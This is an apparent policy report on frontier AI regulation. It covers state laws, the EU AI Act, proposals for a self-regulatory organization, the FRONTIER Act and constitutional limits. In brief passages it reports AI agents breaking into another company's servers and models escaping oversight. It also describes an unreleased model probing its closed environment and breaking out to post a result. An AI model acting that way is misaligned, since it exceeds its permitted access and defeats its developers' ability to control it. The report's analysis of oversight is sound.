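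These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company with excellent security would score zero if it told nobody about it, and a company could score well by exaggerating its precautions. Several of the 16 companies also do not build frontier models. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promises than that companies break them. NERC's trial program in 2000 had the same difficulty with self-certifications.

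### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the industry has to the old voluntary reliability council. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas. Members use it to coordinate how they manage risks, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

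Congress has given the Forum no authority, and no government body supervises it. The Forum cannot make a developer join, so it has no power over xAI, which is not a member. A member that disliked its recommendations could leave. The White House accord of September 2026 includes xAI, but it is also voluntary.

### Three state laws from one template

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to use the same core template.

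All three laws cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The EU column in the table covers providers of the most advanced models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
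|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the code calls for outside evaluation of models |
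| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who seeks or imposes the fine | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | European Commission |

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using a model inside the company. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though it could comply by disclosing that none did.

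Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine. But unlike a utility, which cannot rewrite the tree-trimming standard if compliance is too expensive, the developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore would not prevent a company from withdrawing a guarantee as Anthropic did.

The laws also do not guarantee that a framework is any good, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

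#### What a developer has to report

The reporting deadlines are short, but the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage) leads to actual harm
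- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert the authorities within 24 hours. But it might not have to report the theft of a frontier model if nobody is hurt. It also may not have to report that its AI agents broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, unless the agents also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes. The grid's rules are much broader, since Regional Entities expect utilities to report violations of a standard even when they cause no harm.

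The public will learn little from these reports. All three states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether a state is enforcing its law strictly, the same problem they have with NERC's confidential cybersecurity cases.

#### What a violation costs

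State fines are small compared with the legal maximum for violating electric grid standards, which is higher for one day of a violation than California's $1 million maximum is for the whole violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. NERC, which enforces the grid standards, seldom imposes fines near its maximum, and nobody yet knows how close the states will come to theirs.

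Smaller frontier developers must report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. For example, a company with $400 million in revenue and a very capable model would be legally required to report an incident but could not be fined under these provisions for failing to do so.

New York has the most room to tighten its rules without a new statute. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and require more reporting. Large developers must fund the office, which sets each developer's share, and must file a disclosure statement with it every two years. A developer that operates without a disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day. As with NERC, the industry will have to fund the office, but its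 staff will work for the state and the companies will have no vote on its rules.

#### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Its governor signed the bill on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the state House unanimously.

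The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

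The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. This is useful because, until now, the only evidence that a company follows its framework has often been its own word. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework would keep a dangerous model under control. The chemical industry's outside auditors had a similarly limited job.

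The developer also chooses the auditor, and an auditor that is too critical may not get next year's contract. A utility cannot choose its auditor this way, because which Regional Entity audits it normally depends on where it operates.

All three laws allow the state to let developers report incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own reporting rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires comparable independent audits. A federal SRO with weak auditing would therefore not replace the Illinois law unless Congress overrode that law.

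### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

A code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Most relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, though Meta refused in 2025. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.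 It also asks them to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

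The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models entered outside organizations' systems. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and wanted more information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

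On December 4, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. An investigation would go further than a request for information but could still end without a fine.

Staffing may limit how much the AI Office can do. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the research group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. NERC's early backlog shows that a regulator with strong powers can still fall behind when it has too few people to process its cases.

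### Pressure outside the statutes

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, though several bills are pending. The federal government has intervened anyway. ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to replace this practice with written standards, so it has a reason to stress how arbitrary the practice is.

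If ARI's description is right, the administration is using a stronger sanction than any in the state laws, because a blocked release can cost a developer far more than $1 million. But a developer cannot design a model to meet criteria it has not seen, and its competitors cannot tell whether they are getting the same treatment. Unlike a utility that NERC has fined, a developer facing informal pressure may have no formal decision to appeal, and it may not want to sue a government that will judge its next model.

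CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation unit, tests models by agreement with their developers. In 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to give it access to major models before and after release. Testing can reveal dangers, but the agreements do not let CAISI fine a developer or stop a release.

OpenAI has further obligations that its competitors do not share. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it before allowing it to restructure as a public benefit corporation, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the change. The coalition considers the most important to be that directors making safety and security decisions must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Outsiders would find compliance hard to check, because a director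 can usually give a safety reason for a profitable decision.

These obligations don't specify how a developer must organize its safety staff. OpenAI has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, after earlier dissolving two other safety teams, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Other employees may have taken over the team's work, so the split alone does not show that OpenAI now does less of it.

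### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also needs employees who will explain what the documents leave out. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

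OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

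The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

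In a joint letter published on October 8, they also denied leaking concerns to the press about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They feared the company might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The public evidence does not show who is right. METR had already published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so the dismissals did not stop that investigation. An employee can also mishandle confidential information while doing legitimate safety work. But because OpenAI refuses to give details, its remaining staff do not know what they may tell an evaluator, and careful employees may say less.

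The state laws give these employees limited help. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients, so it might not protect Korbak's conversations with METR even if his account is correct. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

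Illinois requires companies to open their materials to auditors from 2028, but its list of protected disclosures doesn't include disclosures to those auditors. The provision could therefore protect an employee who tells the attorney general about a danger, but not one who tells an auditor.

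## The 2026 proposals for an AI self-regulatory organization and their critics

Five proposals would have a private body write safety rules for frontier AI developers under federal supervision. Four date from 2026, and the fifth, from 2024, was modeled on the power grid. Most specify what the body would test for but include little detail about what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

### From the power grid to a "FARO"

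Christopher Covino, an AI policy fellow, argued for regulating AI the way the electric grid is regulated in a 2024 essay for CEPA, a foreign-policy research center. He thought senators were putting too much responsibility on organizations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, and too little on developers, which he compared to regulating drivers but not carmakers. He suggested that Congress give legal authority to an industry body overseen by a technically competent agency. The body could perhaps grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' voluntary association.

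Covino's argument was mainly political. A California bill had proposed a new state division to write and enforce AI standards, but it changed greatly after the industry and others attacked it. He thought a similar bill had no chance in Congress. But Republicans had sponsored a non-government regulator for the cybersecurity of water utilities, with the industry's support. He admitted that technology giants have far more influence over legislators than small water utilities do, and that the grid's system took decades to develop. He did not specify in his essay who would test models, who would pay or what the penalties would be.

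Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, published a fuller plan in April 2026. He wanted binding rules so that developers that spend longer on safety would not fall behind their competitors. In his first version, Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors, and the developers' fees would fund the SRO.

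In his example of how a rule might work, a new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, so its developer must run more safety tests before releasing it. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If the developer releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum does nothing, the agency can sue to suspend the model.

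In June Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* names NERC and FINRA as models, along with the American Medical Association and state bar associations. These bodies have very different powers. A utility cannot opt out of NERC's standards, but a doctor can practice without joining the American Medical Association.

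The FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it. But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) that it would verify "independent, voluntary audits". If the audits are voluntary, the FARO would have little power over a developer that refuses one, unless the developer's customers or the government insist on it.

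Demis Hassabis published his essay on July 14, less than three weeks later. His proposed body would test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safety controls. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Developers would only be "encouraged" to adopt other good practices, such as strong cybersecurity and vetting key employees.

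The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, an idea that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported prominently. Hassabis does not say what would happen to a developer that ignored a slowdown, or to one that released a model without passing the tests. The missing penalty for ignoring a slowdown may matter more, because a company could train a model in secret while its competitors paused, whereas an unapproved release would be visible to everyone.

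Kahn reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called the plan "thoughtful". David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it had merit and was better than direct government regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. Hassabis would make the tests mandatory once they had proved "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that or by when. The grid's voluntary council also had no deadline for making its rules mandatory, and they stayed voluntary for nearly four decades.

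Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to the report, republished by Claims Journal, the plan was an attempt to satisfy both Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI companies, which wanted an end to unpredictable federal restrictions. Both industries would help set the standards, so some of the likely victims of an unsafe model would have a say in its regulation. The report left open what tests the regulator would use, who would fund it and what the SEC would do as its supervisor.

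The table compares these plans with the revised design that Thomas published on July 30.

| | Covino | Thomas (July) | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | AI developers | US frontier developers; foreign ones must comply but cannot vote | Frontier developers, though Google calls the audits voluntary | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Not reported |
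| Who writes the rules | An industry body | The SRO's staff, with approval from its board and the supervisor | The FARO | The standards body | The regulator, with AI and Wall Street companies |
| Who tests models | Not stated | The SRO's enforcement staff | Auditors, with the FARO overseeing them | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The regulator, by unknown methods |
| Who can block a release | Not stated | The SRO, if a model fails its tests | Unclear | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | Not reported |
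| Who pays | Not stated | Companies that supply computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Who supervises | A new or existing agency | A new agency built from part of CAISI | A federal agency | The federal government | The SEC |
| What follows a breach | The industry body enforces, by unstated means | Extra tests or monitoring from the SRO; suspension or large fines from the supervisor | Not described | Not stated | Not reported |

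Thomas noticed the same gap. He wrote that enforcement was the least developed part of the proposals, which did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed or defied a decision.

### How Thomas's organization would work

#### The board and the supervisor

Thomas's July design no longer gives each company a seat. Member developers would instead elect a smaller group of industry governors, so that no company could count on a seat to push rules that favored it. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three seats.

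A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the board. Each candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto anyone elected. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

These rules protect a governor who angers the developers or the White House from losing the seat midterm. But the rules also let the industry governors block any independent candidate they consider too strict. Thomas accepts this veto because he wants independent governors whom the industry respects.

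Thomas relies on the board for independence because he no longer expects it from federal agencies. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas sees no reason to prefer one as supervisor. He considers the SEC unsuitable because it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge a model's cyber or biological dangers. He would build a new supervisor within the Commerce Department from CAISI's model testing and its coordination with other agencies.

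The supervisor could order the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, as FERC can with NERC. If the SRO's response was inadequate, the supervisor could impose its own rule, which FERC cannot do. Thomas would let the supervisor edit rules only on the SRO's assigned subjects and let courts review disputes, to keep a political appointee from taking over the rule-writing.

He also hopes the supervisor's power would make the SRO work faster. Without it, he argues, the SRO's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop.

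#### Examiners and penalties

The SRO's examiners, who would be separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit a developer's choice of training data, its training methods and its monitoring after release. Even models that a company used only internally would have to pass safety evaluations.

Tests that apply only at release can miss serious problems. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post a result on GitHub, a code-sharing website, but was running in a closed environment. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in that environment, then broke out and posted the result. The pre-release review that Hassabis proposes would have come too late to prevent this.

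A developer that disputed a finding would first enter settlement talks to fix the problem. If the case did not settle, it would go to formal adjudication, with appeals to the SRO's board, the supervisor and a federal court. Thomas expects the SRO to impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model, and the supervisor to handle suspensions and substantial fines. His April proposal gave the Forum itself the power to suspend and fine developers.

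Thomas does not say how large the fines would be, how long an appeal could take, or whether a developer could keep selling a model during the appeal. That last point might determine whether a suspension hurts the developer, since a six-month appeal could take up much of a model's commercial life.

He gives three reasons why the SRO would enforce its rules: the statute would require it to, the supervisor could step in if it did not, and companies would want examiners to look closely at their rivals. The last reason is the weakest, because members might also prefer to go easy on one another, knowing that each could be the next to fail a test.

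#### Money and staff

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, 300 engineers would cost $300 million a year before the SRO bought any computing power. He proposes to pay for this with a levy on compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips AI models run on. They would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set the levy's minimum and maximum as a share of spending on computing.

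Such a levy would also charge people who run foreign or freely downloadable models on American computers. Thomas argues that it would weaken any single developer's financial influence over the SRO. The effect may be smaller than he suggests, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon are major compute providers as well as members of the Frontier Model Forum.

Each developer would also name safety officers, who would together form a committee with direct access to the SRO's board. Thomas borrowed this idea from NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee. Officers who sign off on safety tests might need a license from the SRO. A license would make them personally accountable. It would also give them a credential and a professional community outside their employer, though the employer could still dismiss them.

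#### Foreign and downloadable models

The SRO could not easily inspect a developer in China, and Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on the SRO's rules. He would therefore regulate the American cloud providers and resellers that offer foreign models. They could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified that the US version followed its rules.

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and run them. Their developers have little reason to pay for American safety tests, so the cost would fall on the businesses that deploy the models. To avoid repeated tests, the supervisor could test models at public expense and keep a public list of those it approved. A business using a listed model would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards.

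Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get an unapproved model. He considers this tolerable because businesses account for most use and much of the risk. But someone seeking help with a biological weapon would probably not use a company's approved service, so his system is better suited to protecting ordinary customers than to stopping that person.

Most of the design needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could refuse to buy models that do not meet its standards.

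### Whether the government should write the standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to letting companies write the rules that bind them. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers have expertise the government needs, but argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not decide how strong it is. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years.

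On September 16, twenty organizations made a similar demand in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted any law to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. They cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight, and accounts from several whistleblowers.

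ARI's own conditions leave more room for an SRO than the letter does. ARI asks that developers not set the standards "alone" and that a government authority have the final say. Thomas's design might meet these conditions, because the supervisor would approve every rule and could replace a weak one. A copy of the electric grid's system might not, because FERC can't replace a weak rule.

Thomas replies that a government agency could work in theory, but that Congress would have to let it pay $1 million salaries, collect fees from industry and skip the usual procedures for writing rules. He writes that Congress has never given an agency all of these advantages, though it has repeatedly given them to SROs. His argument is strongest on pay, but an agency may not need to match the companies' salaries if it can borrow their engineers for advice and make the final decision itself.

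ARI would also have the government test the models at first, because the market for private testers is not yet established. Private firms could gradually take over as that market developed, but the government would have to approve them and could always step in.

### One body or several

The Cato Institute objects that a single SRO would concentrate power. The SRO might write the tests, inspect the companies, judge disputes and block releases, and so decide which companies could compete. Courts and Congress would then demand close government supervision, partly for constitutional reasons, and the SRO would acquire the delays and procedures that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato thinks this is roughly what happened to self-regulation in the securities industry.

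Its alternative is a group of smaller private bodies, each supervised by an agency with existing expertise in its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies could develop tests and carry out audits, but would need a federal agency's approval to punish a company or keep a model off the market. CAISI would define which models are covered and set a minimum standard for all the tests.

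This plan addresses a real weakness of putting AI under the SEC by making it easier to assign dangers to agencies with the relevant expertise. But some dangers have no obvious agency. For example, no agency has long experience with models that escape their developers' control. Developers would also have a reason to look for the most lenient of the competing evaluators. Cato acknowledges this risk and relies on CAISI's minimum standard to contain it.

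In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider an SRO reasonable but think its success depends on details that the proposals leave open. They compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. They also point out that testers today see only what a developer agrees to show them, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement.

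Two of their concerns have no close parallel at FINRA. First, a body with early access to every frontier model would become a major target for spies, and its findings could be national security secrets. Second, there is no settled science for measuring how dangerous a model is. A test can become too easy within months, and a certificate is weak evidence about a model that has changed since the test. A government agency would face the same measurement problem, so it is a stronger argument against strict pass-or-fail rules than against an SRO.

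Nguyen and colleagues would separate the jobs of defining what counts as safe, building the testing tools and evaluating the models. AI companies could pay for shared tools, but not for defining "safe". Their plan conflicts with Thomas's, in which a levy that reaches developers through their computing bills would pay for everything. It also raises the question of where neutral money would come from. If Congress provided it, the standard-setters would depend on the yearly appropriations that Thomas wants to avoid.

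A narrow SRO may also struggle to win public trust. Thomas deliberately leaves job losses and copyright to others. Nguyen and colleagues expect people to distrust a body that ignored their worries about jobs, privacy and inequality. A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem, as well as recommending rules.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's alternatives

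OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes strengthening CAISI instead of creating an SRO. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, and these evaluations would become compulsory once it had enough staff and equipment. Large developers would also hire independent auditors every year, and federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

Under this plan, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the system by underfunding CAISI, without changing the law.

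In July, Axios described Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as agreeing on a rough framework in which outsiders would test models before release and a US-led body could limit access to dangerous ones. They seem to agree on testing, but they differ on the power to stop a release. Amodei wants an agency to have that power from the start, Hassabis would add it later, and OpenAI's June text would not grant it.

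### Where federal policy stands in December 2026

The Bessent plan does not appear to have advanced since July, when President Trump had not yet seen it. On September 29 the administration chose the voluntary White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to that summer's safety failures. Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's text mentions future "laws or regulations", so it does not rule out something stronger.

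#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed House bill, H.R. 9925, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license private verifiers, rather than create an SRO. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) sets out three levels of duty, each of which includes the duties of the levels below it.

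| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model on more than 10²⁶ operations | Report serious incidents and publish the risks of each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

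Unlike the auditors under Illinois's law, the verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines good enough as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could reasonably disagree about whether a company's precautions meet that standard. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate before granting a license.

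The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, so developers could not run them as members run an SRO. In April Thomas criticized a California bill with similar verifiers because participation was voluntary and developers had no direct role in setting standards. His first complaint does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, which would make verification compulsory for the largest companies. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the act for using private specialists and leaving Commerce a limited role. But a developer would still choose and hire its verifier, as in Illinois. The verifier's main incentive to be strict would be the risk of losing its license if models it had approved proved unsafe.

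The enforcement provisions are much more specific than those in the SRO proposals. Breaking the reporting or verification rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

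A developer could challenge an order at an expedited hearing and then in federal court in Washington. Such orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and would replace much of the informal pressure that developers complained about in 2026. The bill would also override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

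Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The other serious bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, are not built around an SRO either. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October, but only a member of Congress can introduce it.

#### The Senate and the midterms

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has said he is working on an AI bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations over it when she published her own principles on October 7, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, has said he wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard that deals with the patchwork of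 state laws.

Cantwell would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set the standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. An aide said that national security experts might, for example, test whether a model could help design a weapon, while a private tester might examine whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell's principles leave penalties for later negotiations, a gap they share with most of the SRO proposals.

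Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will take over the majority in January. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Before the election, Roll Call noted that a Democratic Senate could return Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee, where she could prioritize government-written standards.

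After the election, a new law will still need the same president's approval unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override a veto. The vice president said in September that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

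## Constitutional and antitrust limits on private enforcement

If Congress created an AI SRO, the first developer punished could challenge the SRO's right to exist as well as the penalty. A private club can expel a member for breaking its rules because the member chose to join. But frontier developers would have to follow the SRO's rules, so the SRO would be using government power, which the Constitution gives to Congress, the president and the courts.

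Challengers often argue that if the SRO is private, Congress has given it power that belongs to the government, and that if it is really part of the government, its leaders should have been appointed as federal officers. Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, made both arguments against FINRA, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*.

### Private bodies must answer to an agency

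Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use government power only as the subordinate of a government agency. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld the role of a private company that helps calculate what telephone carriers owe a federal fund. The government appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures before they took effect.

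Horse racing is the hardest recent constitutional test of private regulation. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not reject a rule over a policy disagreement. The FTC had told people who objected to a rule on horseshoes that it lacked the power to question the Authority's views.

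Congress then gave the FTC power to rewrite the Authority's rules, in wording borrowed from the SEC's powers over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making system have upheld it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

Courts disagree about whether the enforcement provisions of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act are constitutional. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that they are not, because the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority can investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's approval. The FTC can review a fine afterward, but by then the investigation is over, and the fine usually applies while the appeal continues. In one case, the Authority fined a veterinarian $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months after its investigators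 found two buckets of a newly banned substance that he had left in his trailer.

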